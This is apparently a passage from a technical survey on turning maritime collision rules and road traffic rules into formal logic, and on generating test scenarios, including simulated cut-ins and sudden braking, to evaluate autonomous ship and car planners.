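where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and "turned" means that own ship has changed course by at least 20 degrees to starboard. The ship thus has 120 seconds to make a turn that others can notice and 180 seconds to end the crossing.

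Two ships again travel at 5 m/s, own ship heading north and the other west, but the other now starts 2,225 m east and 2,225 m north of own ship. They would meet after 445 seconds. The other ship lies 45 degrees to starboard of own ship's heading and points 90 degrees to the left of it, so the first two conditions hold from the start. The third holds from the 30-second step, when 415 seconds remain. If neither ship has turned by 80 seconds, the crossing still exists and the rule applies, with its time limits counted from the 20-second step. Own ship must have turned by 140 seconds and ended the crossing by 200 seconds.

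A test of this rule has to start with the ships far enough apart that the crossing has not yet begun. In the earlier example, the second ship started only 1,000 m to the east and north, so the crossing existed from the first moment. The change from "no crossing" to "crossing" that starts the clock never occurred, and own ship would have passed the test whatever it did.

Krasowski and Althoff checked their formulas on AIS tracks from January 2019. They selected moving vessels that had come near each other off Florida (364 vessels), the middle of the US East Coast (447) and the upper West Coast (487). Vessels complied with each rule in 98 to 100% of cases, and on average 98% of vessels obeyed all of them. Krasowski and Althoff had expected high compliance because ships on the open sea have plenty of room to keep apart.

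This suggests that the formulas don't classify ordinary traffic as breaking the rules. It is much weaker evidence of how well crews give way, because a vessel that never entered a crossing counts as having obeyed the crossing rule. The paper doesn't report how many vessels the give-way rules applied to.

### Encounters that change type

Bearings change as ships move, so an encounter can begin as one type and come to look like another. Suppose a fast ship overtakes a slower one on the slower ship's starboard side, on a slightly converging course. As the fast ship draws level, it leaves the sector that defines overtaking, and a formula that uses only the current moment would classify the encounter as a crossing in which the slower ship has to give way. Rule 13 doesn't allow this switch, because it requires an overtaking vessel to keep clear until it is finally past.

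Torben and colleagues, who wrote the COLREGs in STL to test vessel controllers automatically, handle this with a state machine. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only under listed conditions. Theirs fixes the type of encounter at the start and keeps it until the encounter ends, whereas Krasowski and Althoff's first formulas determined the type again at every step.

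Krasowski and Althoff (2024) use a similar solution in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. Their chart has separate states for no conflict, standing on, each of the three give-way situations, and emergencies. Once one give-way rule applies, the other two cannot apply until the collision course has ended. An emergency overrides everything else, and the duty to stand on has the lowest priority.

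They also changed how a give-way duty ends. The old formula was satisfied once the crossing was over, even if the other ship had only moved out of the right-hand sector and the two were still on a collision course. The new formula requires the collision course to end.

### A safe distance on the road

German traffic law says that a driver must generally keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that uses a language model to make driving decisions, includes a formal version of this rule. The required gap, with the terms rearranged, is

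d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b).

Here v is the speed of the following car, t its reaction time and a its strongest braking, while u and b are the speed and strongest braking of the car ahead. The first term is the distance the following car covers before it reacts, the second is its braking distance and the third is the braking distance of the car ahead. The rule then becomes "always, if a vehicle is ahead, the gap is greater than d".

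If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s², the two braking distances cancel. With a reaction time of half a second, the required gap is 15 m.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an influential model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, makes more cautious assumptions. The follower may still be speeding up during its reaction time, at a rate c, and may then brake only moderately, at a rate m, while the leader brakes as hard as it can:

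d = v·t + ½c·t² + (v + c·t)²/(2m) − u²/(2b).

With c = 3 m/s², m = 4 m/s² and the other values unchanged, the required gap is about 83 m. A car following at 50 m would pass under the first formula and fail under the second, although both express the same idea.

Either version also needs an exception for cars that cut in. Otherwise, the driver behind would break the rule as soon as another car entered the gap, so a fair formula gives that driver a few seconds to restore the distance.

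Other road rules took longer to formalise. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that STL versions covered basics such as staying in lane, speed limits and the RSS distance, but not overtaking or zipper merging, in which cars from two lanes take turns. Mehdipour and colleagues report that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote a set of motorway rules based on German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. The court decisions were useful because judges have sometimes had to decide what a vague rule requires in a particular case.

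### Rules that pass because nothing happened

Most traffic rules have the form "if this situation arises, then do that". In logic, "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so a run in which A never happens satisfies the rule. This is called vacuous satisfaction. For example, a planner that never meets another ship satisfies the crossing rule in every run.

It also distorts robustness. By the table above, the value of "if A then B" is the larger of −A and B. Suppose a ship never comes near an encounter, so A is −40. The rule then scores at least +40, which wrongly suggests excellent seamanship. Now suppose an encounter only just qualifies, so A is +1, and the ship misses the required manoeuvre by a wide margin, so B is −8. The score is the larger of −1 and −8, which is −1, so a serious failure appears to be a slight one.

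Interface-aware STL, which Ferrère and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by scoring the rule's trigger and the ship's response separately. One score measures how far the run was from triggering the rule, and is positive only if the rule never applied. The other measures how well the ship responded, and is infinite if there was nothing to respond to. In the second example, the response correctly scores −8.

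Müller and colleagues use this method for their give-way rules. The separation matters in practice because a planner they trained on random scenarios met no persistent encounter in about 69% of its 10,000 test runs. A pass rate over all the runs would mostly have measured how often no such encounter occurred.

Some vacuous passes are deserved, however. A planner that turns in the first minute may end the collision course before the crossing has lasted the required 60 seconds. It complied with the law unusually early, but the program records no encounter. Krasowski and Althoff's later version handles this by predicting whether the encounter would persist if both ships kept course and speed.

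### Conditions measured in different units

The definition of a crossing joins conditions on position, angle and velocity with "and", so its robustness is the smallest of three numbers in different units. Suppose the other ship is 800 m inside the boundary of the right-hand sector, its heading is 0.3 radians (17 degrees) inside the permitted range and the relative velocity is 2 m/s inside the collision cone. The robustness is then 0.3, set by the angle alone, and the other ship could move 700 m closer to the sector boundary without changing the robustness. The angle hides changes in the other two conditions only because its value is small when measured in radians.

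Müller and colleagues convert the values to times by dividing distances by the vessel's maximum speed, angles by its maximum rate of turn and speeds by its maximum acceleration. For a vessel with limits of 10 m/s, 0.03 radians per second and 0.05 m/s², the three values become 80, 10 and 40 seconds. Each is roughly the time the vessel would need, at its limits, to make its condition false. The angle still sets the score, but now because it is the condition the vessel could change soonest.

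Rescaling never turns a pass into a fail, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. Rescaling does matter when a search program uses the score to choose which scenario to try next. The conversion is imperfect because, for the give-way turn, Müller and colleagues divide an angle by an angular acceleration, which gives seconds squared instead of seconds.

### Rules that conflict

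The COLREGs assign duties between pairs of ships, and with three ships those duties can contradict each other. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one vessel is overtaking own ship while another crosses its path. Own ship has to keep its course for the first and turn to starboard for the second, so a test that requires both will fail every planner. This is why Müller and colleagues, and Krasowski and Althoff (2024), limit themselves to two vessels.

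Rule 2(b) settles part of the conflict. It requires ships to allow for special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger", so avoiding a collision comes first. But it doesn't specify whether a ship should then break its duty to give way or its duty to stand on. Lercher and colleagues keep this gap in their formal version by ranking collision avoidance above both duties and leaving the two duties unranked.

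They then check, for each violation, what else the ship could have done while the others acted as they did. If none of its available manoeuvres would have satisfied the rule, the violation is "unsatisfiable". If some would have, but only by doing worse on another rule that ranks higher or is not ranked against it, the violation is "forced". Any other violation is the ship's fault.

In one of the researchers' seven test encounters, three ships form a triangle, and each must give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turn to starboard and so break their duty to stand on. The audit classes these violations as forced, like every other violation in the seven encounters. This result depends on which manoeuvres the researchers made available. Each ship in the triangle had 41, and a larger set might include a way to obey both duties. Testers can use the audit to discard failures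 that no planner could have avoided.

On the road, the corresponding tool is a rulebook, a set of rules with priorities. It might put keeping clear of pedestrians above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a pass-or-fail test that Xiao and colleagues built on this idea. A car fails if it could have taken another path that broke only less important rules. A car that crosses a lane marking to keep clear of a pedestrian can pass this test, although it would fail one that required it to obey every rule.

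### What the wording leaves to judgement

*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the COLREGs contain few measurable quantities and are written for human seafarers. Krasowski and Althoff formalize "early and substantial" action as a turn of 20 degrees within 120 seconds. A ship that turns 15 degrees while still far away and passes a mile clear violates the formula. So does one that only slows down to let the other pass, although Rule 8 allows ships to reduce speed or stop.

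The formula is also stricter than the law for the stand-on vessel. Under Rule 17, that vessel may act once the other vessel fails to give way, and must act when the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. The 2024 version has a rule for holding course and a rule for emergencies, but none that permits the stand-on vessel to act earlier. A planner that turns early, as the law permits, will therefore break the formula's stand-on rule.

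Emergencies are even harder to formalize. Krasowski and Althoff's program computes every position the other ship could reach within a set time and flags an emergency if own ship, holding its course, could meet it there. This determines when the duty to act begins, but not what the ship must do. Krasowski and Althoff write that they can't specify that formally because the COLREGs don't explain how to "minimize risk". Instead, they designed an emergency controller and defined the required manoeuvre as what that controller does. This definition works for building a planner, but as a test of somebody else's planner, it would fail a ship that escaped safely in a different way.

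Formulas can't fully capture good seamanship. Rule 2 holds a crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen or by special circumstances. For example, an experienced master may keep further from a fishing boat that is behaving erratically, or avoid a turn towards shallow water. Engineers can add a formula for each example they think of, but the rule exists partly to cover cases nobody thought of.

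Road rules also rely on judgement. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that when a vehicle passes a pedestrian, no obvious combination of distance and speed separates a safe approach from one that looks dangerous to the pedestrian. They suggest learning such thresholds from data. This should work best for everyday situations, since recordings contain few dangerous ones.

### How thresholds decide who complies

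Changing a threshold can change a ship's legal duty. The COLREGs don't give an exact angle for a head-on encounter. Krasowski and Althoff's first version counts an encounter as head-on if the other ship lies within 5 degrees of own ship's bow and its course is within 5 degrees of directly opposite to own ship's. Dietrich and colleagues use 10 degrees for both limits.

Suppose two ships with equal speeds are on a collision course, and each sees the other 4 degrees off its bow. Their courses are then 8 degrees from exactly opposite. With the 10-degree setting, this is a head-on encounter and both ships must turn to starboard. With the 5-degree setting, the courses are too far from opposite for a head-on encounter, but each ship is still in the other's front sector, so it isn't a crossing either. No give-way or stand-on rule then applies to either ship.

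Widening the angle only moves this gap. At 10 degrees, ships that see each other 7 degrees off the bow fall into it. The law has no such gap, since a vessel in doubt must treat the situation as head-on. Krasowski and Althoff's first rule set has a separate safe-distance rule that would register a violation once the ships were within 300 seconds of colliding, but a tester who used only the give-way rules would record a pass even if the ships sailed into each other.

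Under the 420-second limit, when two ships cross at right angles at 15 knots, the duty to give way begins when they are about 2.5 nautical miles apart. Krasowski and Althoff accept that this may be too cautious near the coast, where ships routinely pass much closer. A planner tuned for harbour approaches could therefore fail the check in many encounters that a local pilot would consider normal.

Formulas can also contain plain mistakes. In their first paper, Krasowski and Althoff write that a collision must be less than the time limit away, but the printed inequality requires it to be more. The paper also counts a turn as a proper manoeuvre only if the ships are still in a crossing when the turn reaches 20 degrees. For two 200 m ships almost 3 km apart in the example above, a turn of less than 10 degrees already ends the collision course, and with it the crossing, so a ship that turns promptly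 fails the formula as written. Müller and colleagues' version has the correct inequality and omits the extra condition.

Testers can catch many of these problems by running the formulas on encounters where navigators already agree on the correct outcome. They can also judge the same runs with several plausible thresholds and ask a navigator to review any run whose verdict changes.

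## Constructing test scenarios from a specification

A planner can only break a rule about cut-ins in a run that contains a cut-in, so testers also use formulas to construct the situations they need. For example, a specification for "a car cuts in at a short gap" might require another car to start in the left lane, reach the middle of the right lane within four seconds, and be between 1 and 15 m ahead of the vehicle under test at that moment. A program then has to find positions and speeds for every car at every time step that satisfy these conditions and that real cars could achieve.

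The gap also depends on how the planner drives the vehicle under test, and the program doesn't have this information in advance. If the planner slows down as soon as the other car drifts towards the lane marking, a gap designed to be 8 m may turn out to be 20 m. If the other car adjusts to the planner's actions, it may cause a collision that no planner could have prevented. The methods for constructing scenarios differ mainly in how they handle the planner's response to the other car.

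### Solving for the trajectories

*Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications for Testing Automated Vehicles* (Klischat and Althoff, 2020) treats scenario construction as an optimisation problem. The input is a road map and a sequence of scenes, each with a list of conditions such as "car A is in the right lane" or "car A is behind car B by more than a set margin". A cut-in takes three scenes: the other car is in the left lane, then it may be in either lane, then it is in the right lane ahead of the vehicle under test. The tester sets the shortest and longest duration of a scene but leaves the exact switching times open.

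Within one scene, each condition is a linear inequality, and a computer can quickly find smooth trajectories that satisfy many of those. But before the switching times are known, the program can't tell which inequalities apply at which moment. It therefore adds a yes/no variable α for every scene and time step, which is 1 while the scene is in force and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last scene requires a gap g of more than 5 m. The program writes this as

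g > 5 − M(1 − α),

where M is a large number such as 1,000. When α is 1, the gap must exceed 5 m. When α is 0, it must exceed −995 m, which it always does, so the condition has no effect. The solver chooses the yes/no values and the motion along the road together, at the lowest cost under a formula that favours efficient driving. A second, easier calculation then adds the sideways motion.

The solver can also establish that no solution exists, by checking first whether the conditions contradict each other and then whether cars could meet them within their limits of speed and acceleration. Klischat and Althoff generated 120 specifications for four cars on a motorway with merging lanes, and the solver found trajectories for 71 of them, in 0.21 seconds on average. Most of the others required an overtaking manoeuvre that the cars couldn't finish within the 8.5 seconds allowed. At a T-junction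 with six cars, the solver found trajectories for all 557 specifications, in 2.29 seconds on average, but Klischat and Althoff had already removed those that put two cars in the same conflict area at once.

The method requires every condition to fit this form, which excludes many traffic rules. It also uses a simple car model that calculates motion along the lane separately from motion across it and does not represent steering. To create a test, Klischat and Althoff include a stand-in for the vehicle under test in the calculation, then replace it with the planner. The test produces a cut-in at the specified gap only if the planner drives much as the stand-in did.

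*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, in its literature review, a later method by Finkeldei and Althoff (2023) that uses reachable sets instead of yes/no variables. A reachable set contains every state that a vehicle could be in at a given time. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between about 29 and 74 m further along after three seconds. If the specification requires it to be between 41 and 55 m along at that time, the program discards the other states and continues from those that remain. If none remain, the car can't meet the specification. The method can also handle nonlinear conditions, including traffic rules. The main difficulty is that sets of positions and speeds quickly take on complicated shapes, so programs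 usually store approximations of them.

Reachable sets can also measure how dangerous a scenario is without reference to a particular planner. The drivable area is the part of the road that the vehicle under test can still reach without a collision, and some programs edit the surrounding traffic until this area shrinks to a chosen size. A small drivable area leaves any planner few collision-free paths, but its size doesn't indicate which planners will find one.

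### Constructing ship encounters

Open water has no lanes to constrain the ships, so the main task is to place them correctly at the start. *Assessing Scene Generation Techniques for Testing COLREGS-Compliance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Frey, Kargén and Varró, 2025) sets two geometric conditions. Every other ship must be within visible range of own ship and on a collision course with it, and no two of the other ships may be both within visible range of each other and on a collision course. The unknowns are each ship's position, heading, speed and length.

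Frey and colleagues compared two ways of finding suitable values. Rejection sampling draws ships at random from regions where a solution is likely and discards any scene that fails a condition. Genetic search keeps a group of candidate scenes, measures how far each is from meeting the conditions, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones.

| Ships in the scene | Genetic search: success | Median time | Rejection sampling: success | Median time |
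|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.1 s | 100% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 100% | 0.33 s | 100% | 11.3 s |
| 4 | 100% | 0.77 s | 9.4% | timed out |
| 5 | 100% | 2.29 s | 0% | timed out |
| 6 | 100% | 7.58 s | 0% | timed out |

Each extra ship adds conditions, and a random draw must meet all of them at once. With four ships, rejection sampling took about an hour and a half of computing time per scene found.

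They then checked how many scenes were relevant, meaning that the COLREGs cover them. Among scenes generated by genetic search, the relevant share fell from 94.4% with two ships to 68.1% with six. They compared these with a benchmark drawn from AIS records off the US coast, which had 3,222 two-ship scenes, 72 three-ship scenes and 4 four-ship scenes. In the benchmark, 30.8% of the two-ship scenes were relevant, and none of the scenes with three or four ships were. AIS archives are therefore a usable source of ordinary two-ship encounters, but testers have to construct encounters with more ships.

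In one of the irrelevant synthetic scenes, a small, fast ship and a large, slow one are on a collision course, each with the other on its port side. The large ship's hull makes this possible, since two points that each had the other to port would pass clear. The crossing rule requires the ship that has the other to starboard to give way, so here it applies to neither. Frey and colleagues call this a missing rule. More general legal duties still apply, but a test based only on the crossing rule would let both ships continue.

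Many of the scenes also give own ship conflicting duties, requiring it to give way to one vessel and stand on for another. Genetic search produced such scenes 39% of the time with three ships and 67% of the time with five.

A method that reliably finds scenes may still not find varied ones. Frey and colleagues grouped scenes by which ships cross or overtake which others, ignoring exact distances, and listed all possible groups. Both methods covered a smaller share of the groups as the number of ships rose. Both also generate only the starting scene, so a tester still has to decide how the other ships will move.

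When the order of events matters, engineers can draw a scenario as a Traffic Sequence Chart. German researchers designed these charts for road traffic and later adapted them to ships. A chart is a row of pictures, each showing the conditions that must hold throughout one phase of the encounter. Symbols represent the vessels, and labels give distances and times. For a ship that passes two stationary vessels, the first picture might show it 100 to 110 m from the nearer one, the next might show it alongside, and the last might show both vessels behind it. Each symbol has a fixed meaning, so a program can translate the row into a logical formula, then use the formula to find starting positions or check a finished run. A navigator can read the pictures without knowing any logic, but has to remember that a chart usually allows anything it doesn't show, such as a fourth vessel.

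The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed a test procedure for autonomous ships that derives scenarios from a hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong, describe the traffic situations in which it could happen, and then formalize those descriptions and the safety requirements. Programs generate concrete scenarios from the descriptions, and monitors check the ship's position, speed and other data against the requirements during each run. The same specifications work in simulation and in trials with real ships. Because every scenario comes from a listed hazard, engineers can justify their choice of tests more easily, but the procedure produces no scenarios for hazards that nobody listed.

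### Enumerating distinct situations

In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta apply VIVAS to motorway driving. The framework searches for situations that differ in kind, since a solver that finds one cut-in can find thousands that differ by a few centimetres. Their simplified model has three cars on a three-lane motorway. The car under test stays in the middle lane, cruises at 5 m/s and brakes to avoid collisions. The other two accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within physical limits. Time advances in steps of one second.

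The tester chooses a set of conditions, such as which lane each car is in and who is ahead, and VIVAS goes through their combinations. For each one, it uses a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a model, to test the claim that the combination can never occur. If the claim is false, the model checker returns a sequence of steps in which the combination occurs, and this sequence becomes the test scenario. VIVAS then fills in exact values and runs the scenario in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an AI driving system in control.

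The AI system may not behave like the simplified car in the model, so a monitor checks whether the intended situation arose and whether the system met the safety requirement. A run counts towards coverage only if the situation arose. If it didn't, VIVAS still reports any violation, because a crash in an unplanned situation may be important and may also mean the model is too crude.

The model simplifies driving to keep the search manageable. Its lanes have no width, a lane change takes one step, and two cars in the same lane must be more than 7 m apart. If that distance is measured between the cars' centres, the gap between two 4.5 m cars is always more than 2.5 m, so the model checker will never generate a tighter cut-in. The four AI systems that Goyal and colleagues selected also drive at no more than 5 m/s, far below motorway speed.

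To avoid vacuous passes, STADA (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) works from a rule's precondition, the part that describes when the rule applies. For example, a rule on following distance might apply once the car under test is in the same lane as another vehicle, behind it and too close to it. Just before that moment, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which can happen in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways. Four of these are physically possible, and STADA tries to produce each one.

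It represents each way as a graph of the vehicles and the relations that must hold between them at the start and later. From the graph, it builds a starting scene and selects different paths for the vehicles. During the simulation, it slows vehicles ahead of the car under test and speeds up those behind, because most traffic rules apply only when vehicles are close together. It can't control the car under test, apart from giving it a route.

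Saha and colleagues tested STADA in CARLA with two learned driving systems, using eight preconditions from Virginia traffic law and a relaxed version of one of them. In 80 simulations, plus those for the relaxed version, STADA produced 12 of the 15 feasible configurations. The best alternative, which placed ten times as many vehicles at random, produced 5 of the 15 in 80 simulations. STADA produced more than 5 after 10 to 12 simulations. The comparison with a language model was a weaker test of STADA because it used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote usable scenario code for only three of the eight preconditions.

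The three failures had different causes. One precondition required two cars to reach a junction in the same twentieth of a second, and STADA produced it when Saha and colleagues allowed a short delay. Another required the car under test to overtake in the opposing lane, which the driving systems did not do even when STADA gave them a route there. That is useful to know, but it means a tester can't examine how safely those systems overtake. The third precondition was one configuration of following an emergency vehicle.

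### When a collision counts against the planner

A scenario is a fair test only if a reasonable response would have prevented the collision. If a car pulls out a metre in front of another travelling at high speed, they will collide whichever planner controls the second car.

Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s, 10 m apart, and the one in front brakes at 3.5 m/s² until it stops, which takes about 32 m. If the car behind doesn't react, it hits the front car after 2.4 seconds. If it starts braking 0.6 seconds after the front car does, it has covered 9 m in the meantime and has about 33 m left to stop. It then needs to brake at

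15² / (2 × 33) ≈ 3.4 m/s²,

which is firm but well within a car's ability. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it would need 5.7 m/s². A tester who assumes quick reactions and a braking limit of 4.5 m/s² would call this scenario avoidable, while one who assumes slow reactions and the same limit would not.

Zeng and colleagues build avoidability into the specification. They start from an ordinary traffic scene, which they call the seed, and designate one vehicle as the attacker and another as the vehicle under test. The seed may come from a diffusion model, a type of generative model trained on recorded traffic, or from recorded traffic with a planner supplying the path of the vehicle under test. The specification consists of clauses in signal temporal logic. Each clause names the one vehicle it may move and the others it may only observe. For sudden braking by the car in front, the main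 clauses are:

| Purpose | May move | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | attacker | brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 s, so that the vehicle under test would hit it without reacting |
| Plausibility | attacker | stay in its lane and on the road, and keep clear of other traffic |
| Visibility | attacker | the attack becomes visible when braking above 2 m/s² begins and lasts at least 0.4 s |
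| Response | vehicle under test | from 0.6 s after that moment, stay behind the attacker, in its lane and clear of other traffic |

The program first searches for the smallest change to the attacker's movement that satisfies the attack clauses, assuming that the vehicle under test keeps to its original path and speed. It then fixes the attacker's path and calculates when the attack becomes visible. The vehicle under test must keep to its original movement until 0.6 seconds after that moment. From then on, the program searches for the smallest change to the tested vehicle's movement that satisfies the response clauses. Finally, it checks every clause exactly and rejects the scenario if any fails.

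Zeng and colleagues tested the method without these restrictions. When they let each clause move both vehicles, it was easier to satisfy "stay clear of the attacker" by moving the attacker away, and only 4 of 400 attempts produced a valid scenario, compared with 284 for the full method. When they kept the clauses separate but solved both movements together, the attacker pursued the responding vehicle. In 41% of the cut-ins, the attacker ended up where it would have hit a vehicle that didn't react, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. When they solved the attack first, this happened in at most 1%.

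The program computes the response using the attacker's future actions, which no driver can know. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a check that doesn't use this information. The vehicle keeps its original movement until the reaction time has passed, then brakes in its lane. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios, and none required braking harder than 2.0 m/s².

That makes the scenarios fair but mild, because a program that looks for the smallest change tends to produce an attack that only just meets the specification. For sudden braking on one dataset, half the valid scenarios required no more than 0.5 m/s² of braking, which a passenger would barely notice. Testers can make the scenarios more demanding by adding a clause under which the vehicle under test must need at least a chosen deceleration to stop. With this value set to 4 m/s², the median braking needed rose to 2.0 m/s²,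 while the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100.

The method also bases the attack on the original movement of the vehicle under test, so a planner that drives more slowly from the start may be too far back for the attack to pose much threat. Zeng and colleagues list adapting the attack to the planner as future work.

### How often it produces a valid scenario

Zeng and colleagues compared their method with a hand-written objective, the usual way to steer a generative traffic model. This objective is a weighted sum of scores for the attack, the response and other goals. They tuned its weights for each type of scenario but used one set of parameters for their own method. They attempted 400 cases, half from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded urban driving, and half from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for testing planners. They checked which results were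 valid using separate code that shared nothing with the specification.

| 100 attempts each | Hand-written objective | Role-based specification |
|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad, cut-in | 38 | 52 |
| CommonRoad, sudden braking | 62 | 90 |
| nuScenes, cut-in | 63 | 69 |
| nuScenes, sudden braking | 67 | 73 |
| Share valid over all 400 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The difference of 0.14 is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.09 to 0.18), but 42 of the 54 additional scenarios came from CommonRoad. On nuScenes, a version of the hand-written objective that automatically increased the weight of any unmet goal produced 142 valid scenarios, the same number as the role-based method. On CommonRoad, that change made the hand-written objective perform worse. The strongest argument for the role-based method is that it works on both datasets without new weights.

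The method's own final check accepted 204 scenarios in this comparison, and the separate checking code confirmed that 203 of them were valid. The final check also rejected 81 valid scenarios, so a tester who uses only accepted scenarios will seldom simulate an invalid one but will lose some valid ones. The hand-written objective has no such check, and 43% of its output was invalid.

Cut-ins and sudden braking are the easiest cases. For a car turning across the path of the vehicle under test, the success rate was 0.13 on nuScenes and at most 0.02 on CommonRoad. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it was 0.15 on nuScenes.

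Zeng and colleagues measured how much variety the method can provide against a list of 37 pre-crash types from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. The list classifies crashes by what happened just before them. Twenty-three of the types involve another road user and suit this kind of generation. The public data contain the vehicles and roads needed to express 16 of these. The other seven need information such as traffic light states, or behaviour such as reversing, that the data or the software doesn't provide.

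When a language model drafted the specifications, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types. Those 11 types account for 46.9% of all US crashes, but the method can't necessarily reproduce that share. Across all 16 types, only 38 of 304 attempts were valid, and four of the 11 types had only one valid scenario each. The largest type, running into a stopped vehicle, makes up 16.4% of crashes, and its four valid scenarios all came from the same short stretch of traffic. The five types without a valid scenario include two cars crossing paths at a junction without signals.

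### Learned planners on the constructed scenarios

Zeng and colleagues then ran two published learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, in closed loop on 100 valid scenarios from each dataset and on the same scenes before editing. They counted at-fault collisions and departures from the road as failures.

| Planner | Dataset | Failures on original scenes | Failures on constructed scenarios |
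|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | nuScenes | 0% | 6% |
| Flow Planner | nuScenes | 2% | 17% |
| Diffusion Planner | CommonRoad | 3% | 13% |
| Flow Planner | CommonRoad | 4% | 18% |

Almost all the additional failures were collisions with the attacker. These failures were avoidable, because the checking code had confirmed for every scenario that the computed response avoided the attacker. A deterministic planner that Zeng and colleagues ran for reference also failed more often in the constructed CommonRoad scenarios (8%) than in the originals (1%), so such failures are not specific to learned planners.

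The failure rates depend heavily on how severe the tester makes the attack. On 82 CommonRoad braking cases, the clause requiring 4 m/s² raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%. On nuScenes, a retuned version of the hand-written objective moved attackers much further from their original paths and also caused more failures, 46% for Flow Planner and 11% for Diffusion Planner. A high failure rate can therefore reflect a weak planner or a severe test, and two planners can be compared only on the same scenarios.

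The constructed scenarios can also serve as training data, because each contains a response that avoids the collision. Zeng and colleagues trained Diffusion Planner further on its original data with different kinds of scenes added, then tested it on 616 critical motorway scenarios. They also measured how far it travelled in the unedited versions of those scenarios to check for excessive caution.

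| Scenes added to the original data | Failures on critical scenarios | Change in distance travelled on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Unedited scenes | 40.5% | +1.3 points |
| Role-based scenarios | 34.0% | −1.1 points |
| Role-based, response keeps a 1.5 s gap | 26.7% | −3.7 points |
| Role-based, 1.5 s gap and harder braking | 24.2% | −4.2 points |
| Hand-written objective, 1.5 s gap | 21.7% | −4.5 points |

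Distance is relative to the recorded driver's distance, and the change is relative to the planner trained without additional scenes. The gap is the time the following car would take to reach the position of the car ahead.

The role-based scenarios helped only slightly on their own. Most of the gain came from training the planner to imitate responses that left a longer gap, and the same change improved the results of the hand-written objective by a similar amount. The planner learned to follow at a greater distance, which prevents many collisions but slightly reduces progress. The choice of program to generate the attacks mattered less. The 36.8% figure probably makes the planner trained without additional scenes look worse than it is, because Zeng and colleagues chose test scenarios in which that planner or the published version had failed or come close to the attacker. This doesn't affect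 comparisons among the planners trained on generated scenarios. The experiment covered only cut-ins and sudden braking on motorways, so it provides little evidence about junctions or pedestrians.

### Language models as drafters

Writing formal clauses by hand takes expertise, and every new type of scenario needs its own. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a language model to draft them from an ordinary description. A type checker, which checks the form of a specification without running it, then rejects clauses that refer to unknown quantities, require impossible acceleration, or let the vehicle under test respond before the attack is visible. It also rejects attacks that are already present in the original scene. The model receives a precise error message and has up to three chances to correct its draft.

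They compared this with asking the same models for loss code, a program that scores how well a scenario matches the description to guide the search. Six models available in October 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, attempted 14 pre-crash types. Specifications led to a valid scenario in 152 of 698 attempts, and loss code did so in 100 of 698. Five of the six models did better with specifications.

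This is weaker evidence for specifications than it seems. The comparison Zeng and colleagues planned before the experiment covered only the official descriptions of the 12 types that all six models attempted, and it weighted each model equally. It was inconclusive, with an advantage of 4 percentage points and an interval from −8 to +14. Loss code also did better, with 124 valid attempts, under a different rule for the size of each search step. Only the specifications came with the method of solving the attack before the response, so the benefit may come mostly from that order rather than from the language.

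The type checker helped modestly. It rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts, including 61 that could not run at all. The rejected drafts produced 3 valid scenarios when run uncorrected and 15 after correction. The checker couldn't catch the most common problem, a correctly formed specification that made no sense on the road in question. In 408 of the 543 failed attempts that reached the solver, the clauses it couldn't satisfy included one about staying on the road. Typically, the draft required a car that started on a side street to stay within the road of the vehicle under test from the first moment, a mistake an engineer would notice at once on a map.

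Results also varied widely for the same description. In 75 cases, at least one of two drafts for the same stretch of traffic worked, but in 52 of these the other failed. Asking for several drafts is therefore sensible, especially as the final check can discard the bad ones automatically.

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models more broadly, to generate, find and edit scenarios, run the tests and explain the results. A user might ask for a Munich junction with light traffic and a turning truck. The language model turns the request into a form with fields for the place, road types, traffic density, mix of vehicles and duration. Conventional software then downloads the street map and fills it with simulated traffic.

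On 200 requests, PlannerForge produced 193 scenarios that a planner could run, compared with 144 for Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based generator that received only the name of the city. Between 92% and 96% of the requested cities, road types and vehicles appeared in the results. These figures aren't comparable with the success rates of Zeng and colleagues, because a scenario here counted as a success if it ran, whereas theirs had to contain a specified attack and a way to avoid it. A planner collided in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of Scenario Factory's, but the comparison doesn't show how many of those collisions a better planner could have prevented.

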